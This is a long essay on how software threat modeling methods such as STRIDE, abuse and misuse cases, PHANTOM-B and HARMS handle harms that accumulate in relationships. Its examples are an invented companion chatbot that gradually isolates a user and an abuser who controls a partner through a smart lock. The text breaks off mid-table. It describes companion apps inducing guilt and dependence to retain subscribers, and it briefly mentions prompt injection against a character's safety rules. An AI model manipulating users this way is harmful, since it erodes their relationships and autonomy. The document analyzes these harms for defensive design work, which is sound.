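# Applying Software Threat Modeling to Harms That Build Up in Relationships

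## Threat modeling and harms that build up in a relationship

Threat modeling is a structured way to find what could go wrong with a system and decide what to do about it, usually while the system is being designed. Software teams mostly use it for security. They look for ways an intruder could log in as somebody else, read private data or take a service offline, and try to fix those weaknesses before release. But products can also harm their users without a break-in. A chatbot that someone treats as a confidant can leave that person isolated, and an abusive partner can control a household through shared devices that work as their makers intended. Harms like these depend on a history of interactions, and specialists disagree about whether threat modeling can find them in advance.

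### The four questions

Much current threat modeling follows four questions by Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, dates their wording to between 2006 and 2014. The team begins with "What are we working on?" and answers by sketching the part of the product it is designing. Shostack avoids the word "building" because it would also include finished parts, which are expensive to change. The second question, "What can go wrong?", is deliberately loose so that more people can join in without arguing over what counts as a threat.

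The team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" by reducing a risk, removing it, accepting it, or transferring it to someone else. Dropping a feature is a legitimate answer. Shostack's example is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity cards which the company never uses again. "Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check that a diagram and some threats existed. It later came to include whether the fixes happened and whether the participants would do the exercise again. He compares threat modeling to measuring twice before cutting, since a sketch is easy to change and a change to running software can affect every program that relies on it.

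### Drawing the system

Teams often describe a system with a data flow diagram, which shows the system's parts, the data passing between them and the boundaries where trust changes. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues in Microsoft's developer magazine, explains the symbols. A circle stands for a process, or running program. Two parallel lines stand for a data store, such as a file or database, and a one-way arrow stands for data in motion. Rectangles stand for people and outside systems, which the article calls interactors. A dotted line marks a trust boundary, and the team does not trust what lies on the other side of it.

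The article's example is an invented company, Fabrikam, that collects accounting files from its sales staff and turns them into weekly reports. The first diagram includes a database that nobody reads, which breaks the rule of thumb that every data store needs a reader and a writer. Another rule is that a process must always sit between a person and a data store, because people cannot write data directly to a disk. The improved diagram shows the sales staff's computers as plain rectangles, because Fabrikam cannot control what happens on them and an attacker need not use the company's own tools.

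### STRIDE

Once the diagram is finished, the team checks each part of it against a checklist. The best known is STRIDE, whose letters stand for six types of threat, each of which violates one property that a secure system should have. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) proposed it to Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products*, an article in an internal journal. According to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, the article was not public for more than a decade. Shostack credits it there as the first to give structure to the search for threats. The definitions below follow Shostack (2007), *STRIDE chart*, a teaching aid from his time at Microsoft.

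| Threat | Property it violates | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonating a person, a site or a program |
| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action that one took |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone with no right to see it |
| Denial of service | Availability | Cutting off or degrading a service for its users |
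| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Gaining capabilities without proper permission |

Hernan and colleagues check processes for all six types of threat. They check data flows and data stores only for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and interactors only for spoofing and repudiation. They admit that this method cannot prove a system secure, because parts that are safe individually may not be safe in combination.

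### Relational harm

Relational harm arises within or through a continuing relationship and depends on the relationship's history, not on any one exchange. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the phrase "within or through" and applies it to AI companions, but harm between two people can fit the same description.

Unlike harm that builds up in a relationship, the whole harm of a cash machine theft can happen in one transaction, a self-contained exchange with a system. If somebody uses a stolen card to withdraw $500, an investigator who knows that the cardholder was elsewhere can identify the theft from that one line of the bank's log.

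A couple might have a smart lock on their front door, which one partner installed and controls through the administrator's account. He checks the log to see when she came home, asks about a late evening, and some weeks later changes the entry codes "for security". Any administrator might do each of these things. After half a year she no longer goes out after work, because she expects to have to account for it. English law covers conduct of this kind in Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*. A person commits the offence only by engaging in controlling or coercive behaviour "repeatedly or continuously" towards a partner, former partner or relative, with a serious effect on the victim that the person knew of or ought to have known of. Under the government's statutory guidance, *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023), one occasion is not enough, and nor, probably, are two incidents ten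 years apart. The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, lists the use of smart devices among the relevant conduct. Its guidance, *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*, warns prosecutors that such conduct often seems innocent in isolation and directs them to consider its cumulative impact.

The AI case is a companion chatbot that gradually displaces a user's friends. A user says she is too tired to feel like going to a party, and the chatbot replies that a quiet evening sounds like a good idea. That answer is fine on its own, but if she gets a version of it every week, the chatbot is helping her withdraw. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls such behavior compositional, meaning that each response can look benign while the repetition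 has a worrying effect. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) observes that several widely reported cases of harm from AI developed this way, over many interactions.

It is hard to say how often AI companions displace human relationships. Nguyen and colleagues read 114 conversations that adults had donated from the companion services Replika and Character.AI. They found some relational harm in 10.5% of them but coded displacement of human relationships only once. That count provides little evidence about slow change because, among participants whose files had usable timestamps, the median chat history covered only about two and a half hours, too short a time for a friendship to fade.

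The same study cautions against treating affection or heavy use as harm. It reserves the term "emotional overreliance" for reliance that has become, for example, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy, and even then it does not assume that harm has followed. An outcome counts as relational harm only if something links it to the AI. If a user loses touch with her friends because she has moved to another city, that loss does not count, however much she chats with the AI.

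### A companion app over twelve weeks

Hollis is an invented companion app whose character chats by text. Its long-term memory stores facts and events from earlier conversations. When a user has been quiet for longer than usual, the app sends notifications that often mention something from this memory. A $12 monthly subscription removes the free limit of 50 messages a day. The company tracks how many users come back each day and adjusts the notifications accordingly, though nobody there wants to isolate users.

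In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compares two American laws from 2025. California's law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions", while New York's also refers to retained user history and unsolicited prompts, that is, memory and notifications. In *Relic and Gumi*, a design for a companion agent, Verì (2026) argues that the memory that makes an agent feel continuous can also make it intrusive or manipulative. He lists engagement maximization, exclusivity and guilt after an absence as failures to design against.

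Marta, an invented user, starts with about 20 messages a day, mostly in the evening. In week four she reaches the free limit and subscribes. Around week seven she starts answering notifications at work, and she skips a regular Thursday dinner with two friends. Hollis's reply is sympathetic, and the next day's notification is a friendly question about whether she slept well. By week twelve she sends 150 messages a day, the dinners have stopped, and she tells the app things she used to tell her sister. If the increase was steady, she has sent roughly 7,000 messages by then. The replies contain no insults, dangerous advice or pleas to stay, so a reviewer who read any one of them alone would pass it.

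### Six letters applied to Hollis

In a data flow diagram of Hollis, rectangles represent Marta, the payment service and the outside company that runs the language model. The trust boundary encloses two processes, the chat service and the notification scheduler, and three stores: the message log, the memory and the account database. The chat service reads the memory before each reply and writes to it afterwards. The scheduler also reads the memory.

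Under spoofing, the team finds that someone with Marta's password could log in as her and continue her conversations, so it adds a second login step. Under tampering, it finds that an intruder could plant a false event in the character's memory for the character to bring up later. Under repudiation, it finds that a staff member could read private chats and deny it, because the system doesn't record who opens them. Information disclosure is the most serious finding. A leak of the message log would expose months of confidences, and a notification on a locked phone can reveal one of them to someone nearby. Under elevation of privilege, the team considers an ordinary user who gains an administrator's rights and can then read everyone's conversations.

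Denial of service would normally mean an attacker flooding the servers until the app stops responding. An interruption can hurt users more here than in most products. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which some users reported grief and trouble sleeping after Soulmate, another companion app, closed. But this category covers only the loss of service. A team that protects availability makes sure that Hollis answers at three in the morning, which is part of the problem in Marta's case.

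A company that ignored these threats would be negligent. But in week twelve all six properties hold. The right person is logged in, the memory is accurate, the records are complete, no outsider has seen anything, the service is up, and every program has only the permissions it should.

Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on system resources, so the lack of an attacker does not explain the gap. Their examples of resources are files, registry keys and data on the wire, and Marta's friendships are not a system resource. The diagram shows her as a rectangle outside the boundary. Only spoofing and repudiation apply to that rectangle, so the team considers whether she is who she claims to be and whether she might deny something she did. The diagram also doesn't represent time, so the arrow from Marta to the chat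 service looks the same whether she sends 20 messages a day or 150.

The 1999 article comes close in a closing section on problems beyond the six letters, where it describes "trust abuse", in which a product from a trusted source violates the user's privacy requirements, intentionally or not. The vendor is the source of harm in this case, but the harm is still a breach of privacy, and Marta knows about the memory and likes it.

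An analyst could stretch STRIDE's categories to cover Marta's case, calling it tampering with her judgment or denial of service against her friends. Hernan and colleagues advise readers not to get too hung up on terminology, so no rule forbids this. But they value STRIDE partly because the type of threat suggests the type of defense, and the usual defenses against tampering are access checks and digital signatures. Neither would help the Hollis team decide whether to send Marta a fifth notification this week. The question "What can go wrong?" is broad enough to include the possibility that she may stop seeing her friends, but without a checklist to prompt them, analysts might forget to consider it.

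There are three main views of what to do about this. The first is that existing methods carry over if teams add new prompts or write out harmful uses as abuse cases and misuse cases. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) does something similar for language models, keeping STRIDE for the whole system and adding a second checklist for the model. The second view, which draws heavily on research on partner abuse, is that the methods need to be redesigned around people who know each other. Shostack gives this view some support in *Who Are “We”?*, where he concedes that STRIDE does not help a woman whose abuser shares her smart lock and regrets implying that threat modeling techniques are universal. The third is that safety engineering fits these harms better because it starts from hazards, which are system states that can lead to a loss whether or not anyone intends it. The disagreement is over whether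 relational harm needs an attacker, whether a team that analyzes interactions one at a time can detect harm that accumulates, and whether anyone can specify in advance when dependence has become harmful.

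## The view that existing security methods carry over with new prompts

On the first view, STRIDE misses Marta's isolation because none of its six threat categories covers it, and a team can fix that by changing the categories and keeping the rest of the method. The best support for this view comes from abuse cases and misuse cases, two techniques almost as old as STRIDE in which an analyst writes out a harmful use of the product step by step. Although their inventors had security in mind, both definitions require harm rather than a violated security property, and neither limits how long the steps may take.

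### Abuse cases

McDermott and Fox (1999), in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, adapted the use case, which software designers already used to describe interactions they wanted. They require each use case to be a complete, coherent transaction, such as a phone call or a cash withdrawal. In their example, Mary Smith inserts her bank card, types her PIN, reads her balance and takes the card back. The use case ends there because the machine is ready for the next customer.

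McDermott and Fox count an interaction as an abuse case only if it ends in actual harm to the system, a user or another stakeholder. If an intruder obtains a session key, the secret that protects one encrypted exchange, the transaction is complete, but it isn't yet an abuse case because nobody has used the key to read or change anything. It becomes one if the intruder then posts the key on a public website.

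This rule suits relational harm well. The analyst has to follow the story until the harm occurs, even if that takes three months. The harm can be to a "resource associated with one of the actors", which is broader than the system resources in Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat. McDermott and Fox also want the harm described in terms from the user's world, so "Marta no longer sees her two friends" would qualify.

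Other parts of the method also seem to allow for time. The analyst describes each abusive actor's skills, objectives and resources, including time. In McDermott and Fox's example, an online laboratory for teaching computer security, an amateur attacker called the Script Kiddie will spend about 24 hours trying to break in, while a professional called a Nazgul may spend up to 90 days. Objectives are long-term goals that an actor may pursue through several abuse cases. Each abuse case describes a "family" of transactions rather than the single transaction at the center of a use case.

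These features help less with Marta than they seem to. The 90 days measure the attacker's working time, not how a victim changes over that period. The members of a family are alternative routes to the same harm. McDermott and Fox draw them as a tree in which one path runs through a computer's file manager and another through its debugger, and any single path lets the Script Kiddie read the course exercises. The harm to Marta builds up over a twelve-week series of evenings, none of which causes it alone. An analyst could write the whole series as one very long abuse case, but the tree wouldn't help with that.

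Emotional exploitation is easiest to write up when it has a culprit. Suppose a growth manager at the company behind Hollis decides to sell subscriptions by making lonely users feel guilty. The analyst gives this person a separate, malicious role, as McDermott and Fox do with a "Malicious Student" in their laboratory, even if the same manager also does ordinary work. Research on companion apps supplies realistic steps. *CompanionSafe* (2026), on safety tests and guardrails for AI companions, defines manipulation to include induced guilt, withdrawal of affection and exploitative pressure to subscribe. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a study of how such apps respond when users say goodbye, describes a tactic of implying that being left hurts the chatbot.

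| Field | Entry for the abuse case "Sell by guilt" |
|---|---|
| Actor | Predatory Growth Manager |
| Resources | A staff account, the usage statistics, one analyst and three months |
| Skills | Writing and testing marketing messages; no hacking |
| Objectives | More subscription revenue every quarter, which the manager also pursues through a second abuse case, "Discourage cancellation" |
| Harm | Lonely users pay $12 a month because they feel guilty |
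| Privilege range | From editing one notification (least) to rewriting the character's instructions (most) |
| Abusive interaction | The manager writes a notification for free users who have been quiet for two days. It mentions a detail from the memory and suggests that the character feels forgotten. A user comes back, apologizes and reaches the 50-message limit. The last reply sounds hurt that she is leaving, and the app offers her a subscription. She pays. |

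Most of these fields are easy to fill in, because there is a person with a motive and the harm is complete at an identifiable moment, the payment. The privilege range fits poorly. McDermott and Fox meant permissions on a computer, such as control of an administrator's account for one session, and they wanted to know the least an attacker would need. The growth manager needs no extra permission, since editing notifications is part of the job. The analyst can list degrees of authority over the product instead, but the company can't simply withdraw that authority, because somebody has to write the notifications.

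The finished case is still useful. McDermott and Fox propose that designers "refute" each abuse case by showing, through argument or testing, that the actor could not carry it out. A 40-bit encryption key might be enough to refute a case with a Script Kiddie but not one with a Nazgul. The Hollis company could require someone outside the growth team to approve every notification, and a tester could then submit a guilt-inducing one to see whether it is approved.

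The same form does not work for Marta's case as it actually happened. Nobody at the company wants to isolate her, so there is nothing to write under objectives. The privilege range has no meaning either, because McDermott and Fox measure the minimum against the harm that the actor intends.

### Misuse cases

Sindre and Opdahl (2001), in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, define a misuse case as the inverse of a use case, a function that the system should not allow. McDermott and Fox keep abuse cases in separate diagrams, but Sindre and Opdahl draw use and misuse together so that a team can see which ordinary features a misuser relies on. Their main contribution, though, is a written template, which they illustrate with a crook who obtains the password of an online shop's operator.

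The basic path lists the usual steps, ending in the misuser's success. Preconditions are circumstances that the system can ensure, such as letting the operator log in over the network. Assumptions must also hold, but the system cannot guarantee them. One example is that the operator does log in that way. If the team can make any precondition or assumption false, it blocks that form of misuse. The misuser profile covers skill, inside access and intent. The worst case threat is the outcome if the misuse succeeds. In the example, nobody catches the crook, so she keeps the operator's powers indefinitely. Capture points are the steps at which something could prevent or detect the misuse.

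Even in this version, Sindre and Opdahl allowed that some misuse is accidental. They later made this explicit by defining a misuser as an actor who initiates a misuse case "either intentionally or inadvertently", a definition Røstad quotes in *An extended misuse case notation*. Under that definition, a misuse case harms some stakeholder if nothing stops it from finishing. Alexander (2003), in *Misuse Cases*, went further and treated icy weather as an agent "intending" to make a car skid. He knew this was a figure of speech but thought it useful because people are good at reasoning about hostile intentions. Sindre and Opdahl (2008), in *Misuse Cases for Identifying System Dependability Threats*, then applied misuse cases to availability, reliability and robustness.

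So the Hollis team can write a misuse case for Marta without inventing a villain.

| Field | Entry for the misuse case "Displace friends" |
|---|---|
| Misuser profile | The staff who adjust the notifications; they act inadvertently and need no special skill |
| Preconditions | The scheduler can read the memory; it can send notifications at any hour; subscribers have no daily limit |
| Assumptions | The user is often tired or lonely in the evening; her friends don't insist that she come |
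| Basic path | 1. The app sends a notification that mentions something from the memory. 2. The user answers and chats for longer than she meant to. 3. She says she is too tired for dinner, and the app sends a sympathetic reply. 4. The staff see that more users are returning and keep the settings. 5. Steps 1 to 4 recur for weeks. |
| Related business rule | Adjust notifications so that more users come back each day |
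| Worst case threat | The user has stopped seeing her friends and confides only in the app |
| Capture points | At step 1, a weekly limit on notifications; at step 3, a reply that suggests another date for the dinner; at step 5, unclear |
| Capture guarantee | Empty |
| Stakeholders and threats | The user loses friendships; her friends and sister lose contact with her; the company risks complaints and bad publicity |

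The stakeholder field is the easiest to fill. Marta's friends and sister have never opened the app and don't appear in the data flow diagram, but they are listed here. The preconditions are also easy to fill in, and they suggest design choices the team could make, such as stopping the scheduler from reading the memory or blocking notifications during working hours. Sindre and Opdahl add that the real cost of a feature includes the cost of guarding against the misuse it enables, so a team may do better to drop a useful but inessential feature. Notifications that draw on private memories are a plausible candidate.

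Røstad's extension also fits here. She marks ordinary functions that are also weaknesses, such as emergency access to patient records. Hospital staff must always have this access, but some could use it to snoop. Hollis's memory is similar, because users like it but it also makes the notifications hard to ignore. Røstad's countermeasures for the hospital are audits and training staff in what counts as misuse. The Hollis team would have to decide what counts as misuse before it could adopt either one.

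The business rule field fits awkwardly. Sindre and Opdahl included it so that analysts could see which rules a misuse breaks and which are too weak. "Displace friends" breaks none of the company's rules and follows one of them. Sindre and Opdahl also expect the basic path to end in failure for the system and its owners, but Hollis's owners end up with a loyal subscriber.

The misuse case is also hard to place in the diagram. In Alexander's version of the notation, misuse cases threaten use cases with failure, as a car thief threatens the driver's freedom to drive. But chatting, receiving notifications and subscribing all work perfectly throughout Marta's twelve weeks. The misuse case instead threatens the Thursday dinner, which is not a function of Hollis. An analyst could add the dinner by widening the scope, since Sindre and Opdahl's own example covers the entire business and its environment,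 but most companies would consider a customer's social life far outside their environment.

Step 5 causes the most trouble because the harm comes from repetition, and the template has no field for how often a path recurs. The analyst can write "for weeks" but can't say which repetition completes the harm, so can't place the last capture point. An alarm at 150 messages a day would also catch people who chat a lot without being harmed. The capture guarantee stays empty because the Hollis company knows about the dinners only if Marta mentions them. In the password example, the guarantee is that the crook never gets the operator's authority, which the shop can enforce and verify on its own system.

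Even so, the template can hold a fair description of what happened to her if someone thinks of that possibility. Alexander makes this point about conventional safety analysis, in which "no work is done on unimagined failures". A team therefore needs prompts as well as templates.

### Longer lists

Security specialists have tried prompts about feelings before. Denning, Friedman and Kohno created the Security Cards, a brainstorming deck of 42 cards in four groups. Three groups are about attackers, and the fourth, the University of Washington's *Human Impact* (2013), includes cards on emotional wellbeing and relationships. The emotional wellbeing card lists loneliness as a possible outcome, and its first question is how the system might affect people's emotional or mental wellbeing, directly or indirectly. A team that used this card to discuss Hollis would probably think of someone like Marta.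 But the second question returns to security, covering harm from unavailable systems, unauthorized alterations and breaches of confidentiality. Denning and colleagues similarly describe the whole group as human assets that a compromised system might damage, but Hollis is not compromised.

Stronger evidence for extending a list comes from privacy. LINDDUN, a privacy counterpart to STRIDE, is named after seven types of threat, such as linking data about a person or identifying someone from it. In *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*, Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026) examined how much of LINDDUN had to change for generative AI. They reviewed the research literature and found 127 privacy threats in a chatbot that answers employees' questions about things like vacation days. They kept all seven types and added nine narrower headings under three of them. Then they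 applied the extended list to an AI assistant that books travel, orders food and writes messages. Only 9 of the 98 threats they found there depended on a new heading, and none required a further one.

One of the additions, "Interference with personal decision making", covers manipulation. Liao and colleagues describe chatbots that tell people what they want to hear, sometimes without anyone intending it, and their examples include users whom a chatbot pushed toward leaving a long-term partner. This is close to Marta's situation, and they covered it by adding one branch to an established method.

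The figure of 9 in 98 is weaker support than it looks, however. The analysts were searching for privacy threats with a privacy checklist, so most of what they found was bound to fit it. Neither of the products they analyzed was a companion. They also had to put manipulation under "unawareness and unintervenability", which covers people knowing too little about how their personal data is used or having too little say in it. A team that followed this definition strictly might give Marta a better privacy notice, though she already knows what Hollis remembers about her.

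A security format can also represent gradual change. Guillory, Borsky and Guingrich adapted the kill chain, a military model in which each stage of an attack builds on the one before, for AI companions. Their version, ATHENA, has six stages: access, trust, hook, "entice/enrage", normalize and actions. They note that every stage can arise naturally from engagement algorithms, without an adversary. Marta's first month fits ATHENA well. The app becomes part of her evenings, its memory makes it seem attentive, and in week four she values it enough to pay. After that the fit is poor, since nothing has inflamed her feelings or changed her view of the world, and her final "action" is to stay at home. Guillory and colleagues wrote ATHENA with national security in mind and do not report testing it on real conversations. ATHENA is some evidence that a security format can represent a slow process, but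 not that analysts would use it reliably.

### PHANTOM-B

PHANTOM-B, which Shostack released in July 2026, is a clear example of the first view in practice. It has eight prompts for the parts of a product that use a large language model (LLM), the kind of model that writes Hollis's replies. Shostack says in *Why PHANTOM-B?* that a team can apply it in under an hour. He contrasts it with lists of general vulnerabilities, since a team cannot learn from them how its own system will fail. The right-hand column below shows what the Hollis team might write if it followed his explanations.

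| Prompt | Meaning | Possible finding for Hollis |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input that the model treats as instructions | A user talks the character out of its safety rules |
| Hallucination | Output at odds with facts, mathematics or common sense | The character refers to a quarrel with her sister that never happened |
| Anthropomorphization | Attributing human traits or intent to the model | Developers expect the character to regret a cruel reply |
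| Non-explainability | Nobody can explain why the model did what it did | The company cannot account for a piece of advice |
| Training issues | Training data that is poor or that someone has poisoned | The model repeats bad relationship advice from a web forum |
| Over-reliance | Accepting the model's results without oversight | No human ever reviews replies to users in crisis |
| Missing security engineering | Neglect of ordinary security work | Too many employees can open the message log |
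| Biases | Skewed answers, for example by gender or race | The character gives men and women different career advice |

Shostack's anthropomorphization prompt may not cover Marta's case, even though it seems the obvious fit. The prompt is "Are we anthropomorphizing?", and "we" mostly means the people who build or deploy the product. They may hope that a model will feel guilt and so behave better, or expect the instruction "Do not do X" to work as it would on a person. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026), a recap of his talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes the error as treating a token generator as if it had a model of right and wrong. A team can correct these false beliefs about what an LLM is. Marta may not hold any such beliefs, because she can know that Hollis is a program and still prefer talking to it over going to dinner on a Thursday.

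Shostack pays more attention to the user in one passage. He writes that chatbots could include cautions such as "I might be wrong" in their answers, but instead carry a small notice at the bottom, even though their designers know that people look at the humanlike text. The danger he describes is still that someone believes a wrong answer.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of risks, uses the same word for a danger much closer to Marta's, which it calls "affective manipulation". Once people see a system as a friend, partner or confidant, its apparent concern can influence them in ways a plain tool could not, for instance when a trusted companion casually recommends a product. This supports the first view, because it suggests that Shostack's list already has the right word but needs a longer explanation of it.

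The term "over-reliance" has a similar problem. Shostack uses it to mean accepting an LLM's results because that is cheaper or quicker, or because it lets someone avoid responsibility. His examples are a press release with bad grammar, code that nobody tested, and a student who thought an LLM's diagram was "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries. In each case somebody should have checked the output, but checking would not have helped Marta. The "emotional overreliance" that Nguyen and colleagues describe shares little with this except the name, since a user can become compulsively attached to a chatbot even when all its answers are acceptable.

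Much of what brings Marta back is also outside the LLM parts of Hollis. The program that chooses when to send a notification, the 50-message limit and the statistics on returning users are all ordinary software. The team would have only STRIDE for these, so it would check them only for security.

He intends the eight items as prompts rather than categories, so that a team can move from a general word to a specific threat without having to classify it afterwards. Someone could read "anthropomorphization", think of users who treat the character as a friend, and write "they may give up their other friends" without a colleague objecting that this belongs under another heading. He also deliberately leaves out defenses, because they change faster than the threats and other sources cover them amply. That is reasonable for prompt injection, since security teams can find plenty of advice on it. But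 if the Hollis team wrote down Marta's isolation, it would find no such advice in its own field.

A team already worried about emotional exploitation would probably identify it with PHANTOM-B, since the third prompt is hard to skip when the product is an artificial friend, but a team relying on Shostack's explanations probably would not. It could answer "Are we anthropomorphizing?" with "Yes, that's the product" and move on to explainability. Shostack writes mainly about harm to the business that deploys the model. Under bias, for example, he lists the threats that the business gives bad answers, that people see it giving them, or that it breaks the law. A happy subscriber who sends 150 messages a day doesn't obviously belong on that list. He does mention chatbots that encourage suicide, but as a kind of hallucination. He also developed the prompts with large cloud companies and global banks,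 whose chatbots people are unlikely to confide in.

In *LLM Threat Modeling Is Fun*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack describes how hard chatbots can be to put down. He observes that a chatbot has instructions to cheer people on and push them to keep going, and he wonders how much of this is good interface design and how much is a "dark pattern", a design that works against the user's interests. He compares it to a slot machine with a conveniently located credit card reader. In his company's course on threat modeling with LLMs, no one wanted to stop producing and start evaluating.

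None of the eight prompts covers this, but a ninth could. It might read, "What brings users back, and what are they giving up for it?" The Hollis team could read that in a minute and would probably think of Marta's dinners. The team could then start on the misuse case, and would get as far as step 5.

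## The view that the methods must be redesigned around people who know each other

A ninth prompt would widen what the team looks for, but the team would still assume that the attacker is a stranger and that the administrator deserves trust. Supporters of the second view think that these assumptions fail when the people involved know each other, and that adding prompts cannot correct them. Most of their evidence comes from research on partner abuse, where the attacker may have bought the victim's phone and know the answers to her security questions. That research has also produced the most developed attempts to threat model a relationship.

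### Abusers who need only the ordinary interface

For *A Stalker's Paradise*, Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018) worked with the New York City office that combats domestic violence. They held 11 focus groups with 39 survivors of partner abuse and interviewed 50 professionals who help survivors, including case workers, lawyers and police officers. They identified 27 types of attack from about 1,000 pages of transcripts and sorted them into four groups. An abuser may own the device or account the victim uses, break into one of hers, send harmful messages, or expose private information about her.

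Few of these attacks take any technical skill. One survivor's husband had bought her phone in his own name, and the phone company would not let her change that. Many victims had shared their passwords while the relationship was still good. The researchers heard 47 accounts of abusers who tracked someone through location services, such as those for finding a lost phone. Survivors often suspected spyware, but the researchers heard of only three confirmed cases.

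Freed and colleagues call this kind of attacker a "UI-bound adversary". He logs in like any legitimate user and can do only what the menus and buttons of the user interface (UI) allow. Ordinary defenses work badly against him. A second login step should stop someone who has only a password, but some abusers had set one up themselves and locked their victims out. The Hollis team chose this defense against spoofing, and a controlling partner could use it to lock Marta out.

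Even research on people who know each other can miss harm done with permission. *Characterizing everyday misuse of smart home devices* (2023), a survey study, looks at harm by friends, family and romantic partners, but it defines misuse as use without permission. That definition excludes the man who administers the smart lock in the earlier example, because he has permission for everything he does.

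Shared history can also change what a message means. A lawyer in the New York study described abusers who post threats on social media in "code language" that an outsider might not recognize. A moderator who doesn't know the couple has no reason to remove such a post. Hollis's replies to Marta pass review for a similar reason, although nobody wrote them to frighten her.

The study shows what abusers do but not how often. All the survivors were women, most had left the relationship, and the researchers recruited them at centers where they had gone for help.

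Freed and colleagues propose a safety review in which an engineer takes the abuser's viewpoint and looks for ways to use each new feature to harm a partner. Their example is an app that shows the user's recent locations on its welcome page. The display helps a jealous partner and is not much use to anyone else, so the company could remove it without losing much.

Such a review depends on how abusers get their ideas, which Turk and Hutchings (2025) tried to find out in *Spy-oT*. At two two-hour events, 25 participants handled smart home devices and thought aloud while they looked for abusive uses. Of the 45 starting points in the results, 23 were the interface, 19 were the physical device, and only 3 were a hypothesis about what might be possible. Turk and Hutchings report that participants at every level of expertise concentrated on non-technical attacks. Some did propose technical attacks,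 such as loading malware through a charging port that had no data line or disabling a device with an electromagnetic pulse, but most of these were not feasible.

They therefore suggest a second description, the "functionality-enabled" adversary, who discovers harmful uses by exploring the available features. This person can do only what the interface allows, but also gets ideas from it. The researchers had asked the participants to look for abuses and given them two hours. The result is strong evidence of how easy abuses are to find, but very weak evidence of how one partner comes to control another over months.

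### A threat model for a smart lock

Slupska and Tanczer (2021), in *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence*, cite a review of 40 papers on smart home security in which only one explicitly addressed partner abuse, and that one dismissed the risk. Slupska (2021), in *Security Through Care*, a talk for privacy engineers, gives an example of this attitude. In a 2017 analysis of a commercial smart lock, Fuller, Jenkins and Tjølsen found that a co-owner could keep his access after the other owner revoked it by putting his phone in airplane mode with Bluetooth on, so that the company's servers could not reach it. They called this "unlikely to be a problem in practice" and advised owners not to share their owner status with "anyone she does not trust immensely". But most people trust their husband or wife that much when they install a lock, so the advice would not stop them from sharing it.

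Slupska and Tanczer keep Shostack's four questions but change what counts as an answer. To describe what it is building, the team maps the features that an abuser could misuse, such as an activity log. To find out what can go wrong, it connects those features to five common threats. It then looks for design changes that make abuse harder. To check its work, it compares the threats it found with survivors' testimony and with what happens once people use the product.

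Four of the five threats closely follow the groups in the New York study: ownership-based access, compromise of an account or device, harmful messages, and exposure of information. The fifth is gaslighting, which means using a device to make someone doubt her sanity or her control over her home. For example, an abuser could remotely unlock a smart lock just before his partner arrives, so that she thinks the door was never locked.

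Their invented lock has "Owners", who can read the activity log and remove other people, and "Guests", who can only open and close the door. An analyst who applied this model to the couple in the earlier example would find that the man monitors his partner by reading the log and restricts her access by changing the codes. STRIDE would prompt the analyst to ask whether he is authorized to do both, and he is.

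Slupska and Tanczer list 19 possible countermeasures. The company could drop the distinction between Owners and Guests, or require everyone in the household to approve important changes. The lock could also notify the other residents whenever someone opens the log, which might discourage "obsessive or routine checking". This last proposal comes closest to defending against harm that accumulates. Thirty notifications in a month would reveal a pattern that one would not, but the woman would have to notice it herself.

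None of these measures is safe in every home. If a victim removes her abuser's access, he may become violent. A survivor may also want the same camera for protection that an abuser wants for spying. Slupska and Tanczer acknowledge that they built their model from qualitative studies and tried it on only one hypothetical device. They would like statistics on how often each kind of abuse occurs.

Their list can include slow harm. *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* (2026) adapts it to connected health devices and adds, in a single line, a sixth threat in which an abuser manipulates the readings a device sends to a clinic. Over time this can lead to misdiagnosis, the wrong treatment and long-term harm. In this case, however, a false medical record builds up, and a doctor could in principle correct it by measuring again, whereas no equivalent measurement exists for the woman who has stopped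 going out after work.

### HARMS

In *Threat Me Right*, Turk, Talas and Hutchings (2025) count only two of Slupska and Tanczer's five threats as covered by STRIDE. Account compromise falls under elevation of privilege, and exposure of information falls under information disclosure. The count is debatable, since an owner who locks his partner out is arguably causing a denial of service, which is also a STRIDE category. Turk and colleagues object more broadly that STRIDE deals with threats to systems, while an abuser threatens the people who use them. They propose a separate checklist, HARMS, with five elements.

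*Harassment* means causing distress through interactions. The team looks for any channel that could carry a hurtful message, including unlikely ones such as the note attached to a payment, and for features that could create a disturbance. *Access and infiltration* covers people who obtain access or extend what they have. A partner may coerce someone into sharing a password, add an outsider to the system, or be the person who set it up. *Restrictions* covers users who reduce or remove another user's access.

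*Manipulation and tampering* means controlling other users, for example by creating false evidence or by blackmailing them with information from the system. The team considers whether the product's features would help someone gaslight another user or would supply information for coercive control. *Surveillance* means observing others without their knowledge. People can do this with cameras and microphones, but also with ordinary logs and histories.

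Turk and colleagues tried the checklist on a smart speaker with a voice assistant and then analyzed the same device with STRIDE. The table below combines some of their findings with the matches they drew between the two lists.

| HARMS element | Found with HARMS | STRIDE counterpart | Found with STRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | The speaker reads cruel messages aloud or plays loud music at night | None | Nothing |
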